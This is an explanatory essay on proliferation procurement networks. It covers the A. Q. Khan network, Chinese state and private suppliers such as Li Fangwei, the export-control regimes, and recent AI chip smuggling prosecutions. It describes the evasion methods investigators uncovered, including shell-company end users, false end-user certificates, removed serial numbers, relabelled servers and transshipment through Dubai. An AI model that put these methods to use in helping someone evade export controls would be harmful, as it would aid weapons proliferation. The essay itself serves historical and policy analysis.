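# The shift from state-linked to private networks in the procurement of dangerous technologies

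## Who buys, who sells and what the controls cover

Many governments require a licence for exports that could help another country build nuclear weapons or missiles, and since October 2022 the United States has required one for the most powerful AI chips going to China. Buyers who would not get a licence look for other suppliers, and the networks that serve them have shifted from state-linked to private. In 1988 China supplied Saudi Arabia with 36 ballistic missiles. Poly Technologies, a state company that the Chinese army had helped to found, negotiated the deal, according to Lincy (2021) in *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"*. In a more recent case, the sellers were private. Fortune (2026) reported that US prosecutors allege a broker named Ting-Wei Sun and a helper used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, so that inspectors would not notice that the real ones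 had gone to China. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

### Three meanings of "state-linked"

Both of these trades could count as "state-linked", because the phrase can refer to who wants the item, who supplies and moves it, or which governments know about it. The Saudi sale was government business in all three respects, but most cases are less clear-cut.

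*Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation*, by Boureston and Russell, describes how H+H Metalform, a small German engineering firm, sold the Iraqi state around $25 million worth of machine tools and equipment for making rockets and ballistic missiles between 1987 and 1990. H+H was a private company, but German banks had refused it credit and an Iraqi state trading company had secretly bought half of it. The German export office issued permits in nearly all cases, partly because H+H declared that the machines would make things like gas cylinders and lamp-posts. Whether this was a state-linked sale depends on whether one considers the customer, the seller or the licensing office.

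The labels "state-linked" and "private" are more useful if they describe only the supply side. A state-linked network is one that a government directs, funds or protects, or that works through state companies, embassies or intelligence services. A private network is a chain of brokers, traders and companies that work for profit without standing direction from a government, even if the final buyer is a state.

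Since the 1980s, supply has changed much more than demand. Lincy describes state-directed firms leading China's nuclear and missile trade in the 1980s and early 1990s, and nominally private companies and individuals driving it afterwards, mostly with dual-use items (goods or know-how with both civilian and weapons uses). Boureston and Russell cite the researcher Bruno Gruselle, who concluded that state demand has always driven proliferation and that only the structure of the networks is new. Gruselle gave three causes: the growth of trade, which makes suspicious shipments easier to hide; the civilian uses of many weapons-related goods, which obscure the purpose of a purchase; and the appearance of suppliers able and willing to sell.

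*An Evolving State of Play* (Salisbury, 2019) makes a serious case against overstating the private role. It argues that elements of the state seeking the weapons ultimately direct illicit procurement networks, which draw on diplomats, intelligence services and state-connected transport. On this view, export controls have pushed states to change how they use these assets, but states have not handed the work over to the market. Part of the disagreement is about where a network ends, so the same shipment can accurately be described as either state-linked or private. Most nuclear networks are still state-linked if the purchasing agent in the buyer's capital counts as part of the network, but many are private if only the brokers and trading companies between that agent and the factory count.

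With AI chips, the final buyer may not be a state either. The servers in Sun's case reportedly went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

It is usually hardest to establish what governments know. Lincy calls the Chinese government's response to private sellers passive at best, but this is a judgement about whether it tolerates them and is little evidence of whether it places orders or pays. Court cases often don't settle the question. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) noted that prosecutors did not speculate about whether foreign governments were involved when Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling AI chips. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because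 convicting Hsu did not require proving what officials in Beijing knew.

### One gauge's route from Massachusetts to Iran

The case of Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, shows how export controls apply to a single item, the pressure transducer. This gauge measures gas pressure and has many commercial uses, but it also helps to regulate the gas in centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, made the gauges in this case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods* explains that exporters need a licence to ship them from the United States to China and may not ship them to Iran at all.

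The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* traces the order from its start in Iran, based largely on the indictment. Eyvaz Technic, an Iranian company that supplied the country's enrichment plants, wanted a particular model of MKS pressure transducer. An Iranian middleman, Seyed Jamili, passed the request to Cheng in early 2009, and Cheng approached an employee of MKS's subsidiary in Shanghai.

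Someone must then name the end user, the person or body that will finally use the goods. The Shanghai employee set up two shell companies and named them as the end users. Other employees falsely listed legitimate Chinese companies as the customers. The reliability of an end-use statement depends on the honesty of whoever supplies the names, and here the maker's local sales staff, who were best placed to catch false names, were supplying them.

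MKS's headquarters then copied the false names into its licence applications without knowing they were false, and the US Department of Commerce approved the applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use exports. A licensing officer works from a file and can compare the named customer with lists of suspect parties, but a shell company that is a few weeks old will not be on any list. This happened more than once. In a related case against Qiang Hu, the Shanghai office's sales manager, the US Department of Justice alleged that fraudulently obtained licences had covered thousands of transducers from 2007 onwards. Hu later pleaded guilty.

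Customs officers compare goods with their papers, which would have revealed little about Cheng's shipments. The boxes held what the papers described, the licences were real documents, and the goods went to China, as stated. Customs checks work better when the papers misdescribe the goods, as they did in the case of Hsu, the Texas businessman. He had acknowledged in writing that his chips could not leave the country without a licence. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that he then sent paperwork describing them as "Computer Servers", and that the first consignment went to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Three months later, Commerce Department agents stopped 32 of his chips in Atlanta.

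The last safeguard is the re-export rule. US controls stay with the goods after they leave the country, so a buyer in China who sends them on to Iran breaks US law. Cheng inspected the transducers in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone, removed their serial numbers, and had them shipped to Tehran in small batches so that the manufacturer would not notice. This is diversion, which means sending a lawfully exported item to a user or place that its export did not permit, although the export here was lawful only on its face. US officers cannot open a parcel in Shanghai as they can in Boston, so the rule depends on foreign buyers being honest or fearing arrest.

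British authorities did not arrest Cheng until 2014, and in January 2016 a judge in Boston sentenced him to nine years in prison. By then he had supplied 1,185 transducers to Kalaye Electric, the company responsible for the Iranian government's centrifuge programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*. The customer was therefore a state, supplied by traders and salaried sales staff. The US government had approved the exports without knowing where they would end up. The indictment named two men and two Iranian companies but no Chinese agency, so it is unclear what Chinese officials knew.

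### The supplier groups and Resolution 1540

Governments decide individually which exports need a licence, but for weapons-related goods they mostly work from lists that they have agreed with one another.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, when seven governments met in London after India's nuclear test the previous year. It now has 48 members. The group describes its rules in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), an International Atomic Energy Agency circular. One list covers items made specially for nuclear use, for which the receiving government must give formal assurances, including about passing the goods on. The group added another list, for dual-use items, in 1992, after a country inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build listed ones. In 2004 it adopted a catch-all control, which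 lets a government require a licence even for an unlisted item that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. The guidelines are not legally binding, but members write them into their national legislation, and each decides on its own licences.

The Missile Technology Control Regime plays a similar role for missiles and drones. It dates from April 1987 and has 35 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The regime describes itself as an informal political understanding, not a treaty. Its members concentrate on systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have more latitude over a second category that includes a wide range of equipment and materials, most with other uses. Private brokers can deal in these goods far more easily than in whole missiles.

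The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods generally. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states. They include Russia but not China, Singapore or Malaysia. Members agree the control lists by consensus, so any one of them can block an addition. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Commission has referred to reports that Russia blocked the addition of emerging technologies. The EU has since listed data-centre chips without waiting for a consensus.

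A broker can get round all three groups by working from a country that has not joined or does not enforce their rules. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, applies to every state. Chatham House pointed out that the Council could make it binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter because it treated proliferation as a threat to international peace. The resolution requires states not to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against such actors. States must also control exports, brokering, financing, re-export and transshipment (moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination).

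The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This excludes a state company selling missiles on its government's orders but probably includes a trader like Cheng, even though his customer was a government programme. The resolution requires states to control exports in both cases, but it sets no common list of controlled goods and no common penalty. A state with few customs officers can also have the right law and still let the goods through.

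### Why AI chips joined the list

In October 2022 the United States put export controls on advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave two main reasons: China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, including to help design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and it was using AI for mass surveillance. The rule required a licence to export the chips to China, re-export them there from a third country, or transfer them between parties inside China. For most applications the bureau started from a presumption of denial.

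Many older controls took effect only when a seller knew that a transaction served a forbidden purpose. That problem runs through Cheng's case, and it is why the chip itself is now controlled, whoever the Chinese customer is. In explaining its restrictions on Americans who support Chinese chipmaking, the bureau argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it harder to tell which items are for which use, and the same reasoning applies to chips. If nobody can rely on the stated end use, a government must either refuse nearly everyone or accept that some of what it approves will be diverted. The bureau still published a model certificate that companies could use in checking their supply chains, though this too depends on the signer's honesty.

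The bureau imposed the control unilaterally and said it would adopt a multilateral one if a supplier group agreed on it. Until other governments passed their own rules, a company in Singapore or Malaysia that resold the chips to China could break US law without breaking any local law specific to chips.

AI chips are easier to hide in legitimate trade than centrifuge parts. They are mass-produced, and ordinary companies buy them in bulk, so a large order is not in itself a warning sign. Pressure transducers have civilian buyers too, but the legitimate trade in chips is far larger. A profit-seeking broker also has far more to gain from chips. Cheng ordered a little over 1,000 transducers in just under two years, for about $1.8 million. Hsu and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's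 *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The company had been inactive for almost ten years before that.

Chips can also be used from a distance. A transducer has to be installed in a centrifuge plant to be of use there, but a customer in Beijing can run calculations over a network on a chip in a Malaysian data centre. Licences, end-use statements, customs checks and re-export rules all apply to goods that change hands or cross a border, and a customer can rent computing power without any goods doing either.

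## How Pakistan's state buying network became a private seller

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a network of foreign suppliers to equip his country's uranium enrichment plant. By the late 1990s he and many of the same suppliers were selling enrichment equipment to other countries for profit. This is probably the best-documented case of a state-linked network becoming largely private, although much of the evidence comes from participants who had reasons to shift blame.

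### What a government adds to a purchase

A government that buys secretly has advantages over a trader because it can post buyers to its embassies, where they have some immunity from local law, and move goods in diplomatic pouches or on its own transport planes. Lieggi's *Technology, not Geography, Drives Current Nuclear Trafficking Decision Making* takes these examples from Justin Hastings, who compared the network that bought for Pakistan with the one that later sold to Libya. Hastings found that the buyers could send goods fairly directly from the supplier's country to Pakistan, while the sellers had to rely on commercial transport they did not control and used far more roundabout routes.

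Intelligence services can also do the buying. Iraq's intelligence service had its own procurement organisation, the Technical Consultation Corporation, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006). A state budget can absorb prices and losses that would ruin a trading company. A government can also shield people on its own territory from foreign courts. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. He won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not pursue the case again, partly because Pakistani security made it impossible to serve him with a summons, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005).

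Salisbury compares these state assets with what a buyer can get from the private sector, and places their use somewhere between state crime and routine national-security work. He attributes changes in that use to export controls, a process he calls competitive adaptation. Lieggi explains the move to commercial routes more simply, saying that they are often quicker and that a diplomatic pouch is of little use for a large machine. She notes that after Khan's network collapsed, other brokers buying for Pakistan still chose commercial operators and hubs such as Dubai, even though their customer was a government. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* describes one such network, based in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, that kept acquiring goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme despite US restrictions.

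If states leave procurement to traders mainly for convenience, they should keep doing so, whereas if controls are the main cause, they should fall back on their own diplomats when commercial routes come under pressure. Salisbury (2021) reports in *Spies, Diplomats and Deceit* that North Korea, which is under very heavy sanctions, still uses its diplomatic missions for weapons procurement and arms trafficking. This fits his explanation, based on controls, better than Lieggi's, based on convenience, but she points out that North Korea has also chosen commercial routes when state transport was available.

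### Buying for the plant at Kahuta

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a tall cylinder, called the rotor, so fast that the slightly heavier uranium atoms drift towards the wall. This leaves the gas near the centre richer in the lighter atoms, which a bomb needs. One machine enriches the gas very little, so enrichment plants connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades.

Khan learned about centrifuges in the Netherlands. From May 1972 he worked for a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. According to Laufer's chronology, he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year the Dutch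 partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuge designs, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

Pakistan started buying before Khan came home. In August 1975 S. A. Butt, a physicist in Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. In December Khan left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The contacts may have been as valuable as the blueprints, because Pakistan's own industry was too weak to make most of what the designs required.

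Khan first worked under the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission but soon fell out with it. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him autonomous control of uranium enrichment, and he founded his own laboratory, later called the Khan Research Laboratories. The laboratory first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, at Kahuta. With this autonomy, Khan could decide what to order, from whom and how much, and the commission that might have checked his orders was now a rival.

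Most of Khan's suppliers were European. Some probably knew what the parts were for, according to a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), but others did not, because similar parts are used in oil drilling and water treatment. The network also obtained dual-use goods from several Nuclear Suppliers Group countries by asking for items that were on no control list, as Albright and Hinderstein (2005) explain in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. The catch-all control that the group adopted in 2004 targets this tactic. It also commits members to consider whether a requested item falls just below the controlled specifications, since a machine tool slightly less precise than the listed one may still be good enough.

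Western governments knew much about this buying and did little to stop it. US intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that they could keep watching him. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after learning about Kahuta, but Laufer notes that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then made Pakistan too important to punish seriously.

### From surplus parts to sales

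Khan's first working centrifuge, the P-1, had an aluminium rotor. Its successor, the P-2, had a rotor of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and could spin about twice as fast. As Pakistan switched to the P-2 in the 1980s, Khan was left with P-1 parts that his plant at Kahuta no longer needed. He also reportedly began to order twice as many components as the Pakistani programme required. Western intelligence services apparently missed this change, understandably, since orders for resale would have looked just like orders for Kahuta.

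The earliest offer on record went to Libya. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell centrifuge technology, but Libya decided that the project was beyond its technical means. Libya had originally said that its dealings with Khan began in 1995. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* explains that Libya corrected the date only after members of the network had given inspectors a different account.

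Iran became the first major customer, in 1987. Two or three years earlier, Heinz Mebus, a German engineer, had allegedly taken part in talks between Khan and Iran about centrifuge designs. Reported prices for the package offered to Iran range from tens of millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. Iran told the IAEA that it had taken only some of the items, including designs and sample centrifuges, and none of those for making nuclear weapons components.

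Libya came back to the network in 1989, and in January 1991 it received some P-1 drawings and components. A UN embargo then disrupted the deal in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists told the IAEA they had seen this equipment and received some of it. So by the early 1990s the network held stock in a trading hub and could supply one customer with goods another had ordered, much as a commercial distributor would.

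Khan also tried to sell to Iraq. An Iraqi intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990 records a meeting with an intermediary who said he represented Khan. The man offered a bomb design, help with enrichment, and materials from western Europe, to be shipped through a company Khan owned in Dubai. The Iraqis believed the motive was money, but they also suspected a trap. They asked for a sample and, by their own account, never received one.

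More detail is available about a sale to Iran in 1994 or 1995 because the man who shipped the goods later talked to the police. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir was a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. He said that, at Khan's request, he sent two containers of used centrifuge units from Dubai to Iran on an Iranian company's ship. An Iranian brought about $3 million in UAE dirhams, in two briefcases, to the apartment where Khan stayed on his visits. Laufer lists the goods as P-2 parts, while Albright and Hinderstein take them to be surplus P-1s. P-1s are more plausible, since the units were used and Pakistan was known to have replaced its P-1s by then. Albright and Hinderstein say Iran received about 500 P-1s in this period, some retired from Pakistan's programme and some made under contract. Together, these centrifuges could have produced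 enough highly enriched uranium each year for about a quarter of a bomb.

Much less is known about North Korea. It appears to have received centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of possible suppliers. State involvement looks most likely in this case, because Pakistan was getting missile technology from North Korea at the time and many suspect a barter deal. Khan made at least 13 visits, travelling with military staff from his laboratory, and programmes under Pakistan's defence ministry were exempt from normal export controls. What Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed.

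### Libya's order and the workshops abroad

Libya renewed contact in 1995, and in 1997 Khan and Tahir met its representatives in Istanbul. That year Libya received 20 assembled P-1s and the parts for 200 more. Two P-2s followed in September 2000, and Libya then ordered 5,000 of them, later raising the number to 10,000. Each P-2 has about 100 different components, so Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the order required roughly a million parts. The finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten nuclear weapons a year. Libya reportedly paid Khan more than $100 million in all.

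The network could not fill an order of this size by selling off surplus, so it decided to have the centrifuges made outside Pakistan. The IAEA found that the know-how came from a single source, while intermediaries coordinated the work and subcontracted the manufacturing. The equipment came from entities in 13 countries, including Pakistan. Typically, a workshop imported metal or subcomponents, made its part and shipped it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate. Someone there repackaged the part and sent it on to Libya.

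The table lists the main intermediaries in the Libyan deal. Most of the entries are allegations that Tahir made to the Malaysian police, and the entries on South Africa come from Albright and Hinderstein.

| Intermediary | Based in | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| B. S. A. Tahir | Dubai | Handled the money, placed the Malaysian order and arranged shipping |
| Peter Griffin | Dubai, later France | Planned a workshop in Libya for making centrifuge parts, supplied a lathe and a furnace, and sent Libyan technicians to Spain for training |
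| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Prepared safety valves and other components, and had European companies' products sent through Dubai |
| Urs Tinner, his son | Malaysia | Oversaw production of aluminium parts |
| Gotthard Lerch | Switzerland | Tried to get pipes for the Libyan workshop from South Africa, but failed although Libya had paid |
| Gunas Jireh | Turkey | Supplied aluminium castings and a dynamo |
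| Selim Alguadis | Turkey | Supplied electrical cabinets and voltage regulators |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Helped to produce centrifuge parts for Libya |
| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Made equipment at his company, Tradefin, for feeding gas into the centrifuges and drawing it off |

The workers who made the parts in Malaysia did not need to know what they were for. Tahir had planned to produce the parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he took the work to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory with about 30 permanent staff. The staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Urs Tinner, who joined as a consultant in April 2002, took back his drawings whenever workers finished a component, and said he was protecting trade secrets. Many of the staff said he also erased the technical drawings on the factory's computer.

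SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German-owned company in Singapore, in grades that the police said were not controlled. Between December 2002 and August 2003 it sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai. The police valued the order at about 13 million ringgit, or around $3.4 million at the time. Laufer gives $13 million, which may be the ringgit figure mislabelled as dollars.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. Malaysia had an interest in that finding, but it is believable because the country's own nuclear experts could not say for certain that the parts came from a centrifuge when police showed them photographs.

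Private manufacturing fell short on the rotating parts, which are the hardest to make, and Libya never received any. Tradefin tried to produce the maraging steel rotors and failed. Pakistan's laboratory had put P-2 centrifuges into service in large numbers, but Libya was still waiting for its first contract-made rotors when it gave up its programme.

Some of what Libya bought may have come straight from Pakistan. Tahir said Khan had told him that uranium hexafluoride and some complete centrifuges were flown from Pakistan to Libya. The IAEA confirmed that about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride arrived in 2000 and 2001, but could not establish where it was made. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon, apparently a Chinese warhead of about 500 kilograms first tested in the 1960s.

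### Clary's thesis and the foreign businessmen

Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, argues that Khan's selling business grew out of one part of the network that had bought for Pakistan in the 1970s and 1980s. He traces this to the difficulty of closely supervising laboratories when a state in a hurry to build a bomb also wants them to be fast and flexible. He also argues that Khan was largely a rogue actor. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes Clary as saying that the dangers to Pakistan were too great and the benefits too small for the state to get involved. Even if his account of the business's origins is right, the state may have known about it.

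Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, puts more weight on the foreign suppliers. Drawing on interviews by the journalist Steve Coll, he describes most of the central players as well-to-do "Anglo-Saxons" who exploited gaps in export laws, mainly out of greed. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, told Coll that the Libyan project was first of all a job. He was three years from retirement and feared that reporting it would leave him unemployable. Griffin told Coll that the world was safer if everybody had "a big stick". The label "Anglo-Saxons" fits poorly, since Griffin and his son were the only British citizens among the middlemen Tahir named. But the wider point that these people had their own motives is well supported.

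Some of the suppliers had also been in the business independently of Khan. Lerch had worked for Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment. It and its sister companies had been major suppliers to secret nuclear programmes in Iraq, Iran and South Africa as well as Pakistan. The Malaysian police, relying on Tahir's account, described a loose network with no rigid hierarchy and no head. But Tahir had reason to play down his own rank, and the police were keen to stress that most of those involved were Europeans.

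Still, the evidence favours Clary on origins. The first goods for sale were Pakistan's cast-offs, and Tahir joined the network through a contract with Khan's laboratory. According to an International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier quoted by the Independent Institute, many of Khan's European and South African associates had first supplied Pakistan and stayed with him when he turned to exports because exports paid much better. Companies such as Leybold Heraeus had been selling equipment for years, but equipment alone did not give a customer an enrichment plant. Khan could also supply tested designs and detailed manufacturing manuals, which he had because a state had paid to develop them. Albright and Hinderstein call these documents the key to the network's success.

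The businessmen's motives better explain how the network grew. SCOPE's factory did not exist until 2001, so it cannot have been part of Pakistan's earlier buying. An order from Tahir brought it into the network. The supply of aluminium parts from Malaysia can therefore fairly be called private, as it needed no embassy, state aircraft or government budget on the seller's side. The term is less accurate for centrifuges that came from a Pakistani government laboratory.

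### The seizure of the BBC China

By 2000 US intelligence had penetrated at least part of the network. The CIA later got inside the SCOPE factory, and spy satellites tracked a shipment from it, according to a newspaper account summarised in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. Pakistan began its own investigation in 2000. Its main intelligence service raided a plane Khan had chartered to North Korea but found nothing, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2001 President Pervez Musharraf forced Khan to retire from the laboratory, but the shipments to Libya continued.

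In early October 2003 the German-owned ship BBC China was sailing from Dubai to Libya when US and British intelligence agencies, working with the German and Italian authorities, diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto. On 4 October officials there seized five containers holding aluminium parts in wooden boxes marked with SCOPE's logo. The Malaysian police listed nine kinds of part, which add up to more than 25,000 pieces.

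The searchers missed centrifuge parts from Turkey on the same ship. These eventually reached Libya, which handed them over. Tahir told the police that he had arranged another shipment through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that this one, which carried Alguadis's electrical equipment, also arrived without trouble.

Khan's customers then exposed much of the rest. In February 2003 inspectors in Iran had recognised a modified Dutch centrifuge design. Iran withheld details of its suppliers for months, while Khan wrote to his Iranian clients urging them to destroy some of their facilities. In October, under pressure to prove that it had not made weapons-grade uranium, Iran admitted having foreign suppliers. Libya announced on 19 December that it was giving up its weapons programme, and it later gave the IAEA details of its payments to the network.

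Early in 2004 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told Musharraf that Washington would disclose what it knew within weeks. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February, saying that he had acted on his own initiative, and Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards. Albright and Hinderstein believe that some members of the network had probably destroyed evidence by then, because news of the seizure had come out too early. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on nuclear weapon design, was in electronic form. Even if investigators seized centrifuge parts and closed workshops, they had no reliable way of knowing who still had copies of the files.

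## How Chinese supply moved from state companies to private traders

Khan's laboratory also bought from a Chinese state-owned enterprise, meaning a company that the government owns and can direct. In 1994 and 1995 the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of China's largest nuclear energy company, shipped the laboratory 5,000 ring magnets, which keep a spinning centrifuge steady. Lincy regards the sale as a knowing contribution to Pakistan's weapons programme because the customer was one of the programme's main research organisations. The customer's name is good evidence of what the company knew, but weaker evidence of how high in the Chinese government anyone approved the sale.

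### Missiles and bomb designs from the state

When Saudi Arabia bought DF-3 missiles from China in 1988, it received weapons and services that a private trader could not have offered. The missiles had a range of more than 1,500 miles, and China's own forces used them to carry nuclear warheads. They were too inaccurate to be much use with ordinary explosives, although China reportedly modified the Saudi version to carry them. No country had sold intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East before, and Poly Technologies, the state company that negotiated the sale, was only four years old. China also helped to build two missile bases south of Riyadh and sent military personnel to maintain the missiles and train the Saudis.

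Pakistan received even more. In the early 1980s China gave it the complete design of a tested nuclear weapon. China also supplied weapon-grade uranium and helped Pakistan enrich its own. In the early 1990s the China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation (CPMIEC), which sells missiles abroad for other state firms, supplied Pakistan with the M-11, a short-range missile able to carry a nuclear warhead. China helped Iran with solid-fuelled missiles from the late 1980s. It also appears to have given Iran a blueprint for the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, despite agreeing with the United States in 1997 to end nuclear cooperation.

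China was by then taking on non-proliferation commitments. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The Missile Technology Control Regime rejected its application that year, but China promised to align its missile control list with the regime's, and partly did so. According to Lincy, major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended after a series of Chinese pledges that began in the mid-1990s. State companies also stopped exporting equipment for making bomb material unless the buyer accepted international inspection.

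### Parts from private companies

From the 2000s, small private firms and individuals became prominent sellers. Lincy found that they accounted for most of the publicly documented transfers of concern from China to Iran over the previous decade or more, with no clear government involvement. One was Sihai Cheng, who sent the pressure transducers to Iran. Another was Zongcheng Yi, who allegedly used his company in Guangzhou to buy maraging steel, vacuum pumps and lathes from unsuspecting American suppliers between 2008 and 2011. US prosecutors moved to drop the case against Yi in 2020, apparently because they saw little chance of arresting him.

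Some of the traders in China were Iranians or worked for them. Ghobad Ghasempour, an Iranian-born Canadian, set up front companies there with a Chinese partner to pass on goods from the United States, Germany and Canada, including a table for testing missile guidance systems. A US court sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

North Korea bought pressure transducers in 2013 and 2016 from a private company, Shanghai Zhen Tai Instrument, which also supplied China's main state nuclear company. UN investigators who examined missile debris traced other components to private Chinese firms, one of which had apparently sold its goods through an electronics market. Many of these parts fell below control-list thresholds. Lincy thinks private Chinese firms have helped North Korea's weapons programmes more with money than with parts. In 2020 the United States indicted people linked to North Korea's Foreign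 Trade Bank over transactions worth $2.5 billion, made through more than 250 front companies, some of them in China.

North Korea was Syria's main supplier, and companies based in China helped deliver the goods, including equipment for making Scud missile propellant. The US Director of National Intelligence reported in 2011 that Pakistan's Chinese suppliers of missile-related items were mainly private companies and individuals.

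This record probably overstates the private share somewhat, because much of it comes from US prosecutions and sanctions. These tend to catch traders who handle American goods or pay in dollars, and a direct sale between two governments doesn't have to involve either. The decline in large state sales is probably still real, since missile bases are hard to hide from satellites.

### Li Fangwei

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is the best-documented of the private sellers. He ran LIMMT, a metals company in the north-eastern port of Dalian. Lawfare's *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* ranks his activities second only to Khan's in scale.

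Karl Lee was a major supplier to Iran's missile programme from 2006 until at least 2014, according to *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023). He sold gyroscopes and accelerometers, which a guidance system uses to track a missile's movement, as well as high-strength steel, aluminium alloy and graphite cylinders. Dense graphite withstands great heat, so engineers use it for rocket nozzles and warhead nose tips. Lincy names the Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, which is responsible for Iran's solid-fuelled ballistic missiles, as a direct customer.

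The US State Department first sanctioned LIMMT in 2004, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014), and the Treasury followed in 2006. American diplomats also pressed China to act. A leaked cable, U.S. Embassy Beijing's *Additional Information on LIMMT Shared With China* (2008), describes a meeting at which they presented new information that LIMMT was still supplying Iran. Zhang Junan, the foreign ministry official responsible for missile issues, replied that China had closed the company, which "no longer exists". He said that customs had confiscated some of its goods and that the commerce ministry had agreed to stop Li from registering new companies, but that China lacked the evidence to prosecute Li, who knew the export laws well. Zhang called the investigation China's most important non-proliferation case and urged the United States not to impose sanctions, because other Chinese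 agencies objected to them and would stop cooperating.

Zhang's account of the closure may be unreliable because he had an obvious interest in delaying sanctions. If it is accurate, the man continued his activities after the company closed.

On 7 April 2009 the Treasury sanctioned Li himself and six entities associated with him and LIMMT, and the Manhattan District Attorney indicted him on 118 counts over his use of New York banks. American diplomats told the foreign ministry about the sanctions a week later and got a much cooler response. Another cable, U.S. Embassy Beijing's *China Informed of LIMMT Alias Designations* (2009), quotes an official as saying that "China's business is its own business" and that China would apply its own export laws.

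The U.S. Justice Department announced further charges against Li in April 2014, listing seven counts that included sanctions violations, money laundering and fraud. It alleged that he had used front companies for more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars since 2006, worth over $8.5 million in total. Many of these companies used LIMMT's address or a slight variation of it. The total covers only dollar payments, so it does not measure all of his trade with Iran.

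Prosecutors could not reach the front companies' money in China, but US law let the government seize an equivalent sum, about $6.9 million, from accounts that foreign banks keep at American banks to handle dollars. The Treasury sanctioned eight more front companies the same day. The Commerce Department put nine of Li's Chinese suppliers on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to which specified exports need a licence that it usually refuses. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Li's arrest or conviction.

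China's foreign ministry spokesman said the ministry "resolutely opposes" such sanctions but that China would deal seriously with violations of its own laws. Li had denied wrongdoing the year before. According to Reuters (2014), he said LIMMT had stopped selling to Iran once the United States began to sanction it, and that the Iranian enquiries he still received were only for legitimate goods. He has not stood trial in the United States, so the charges remain allegations.

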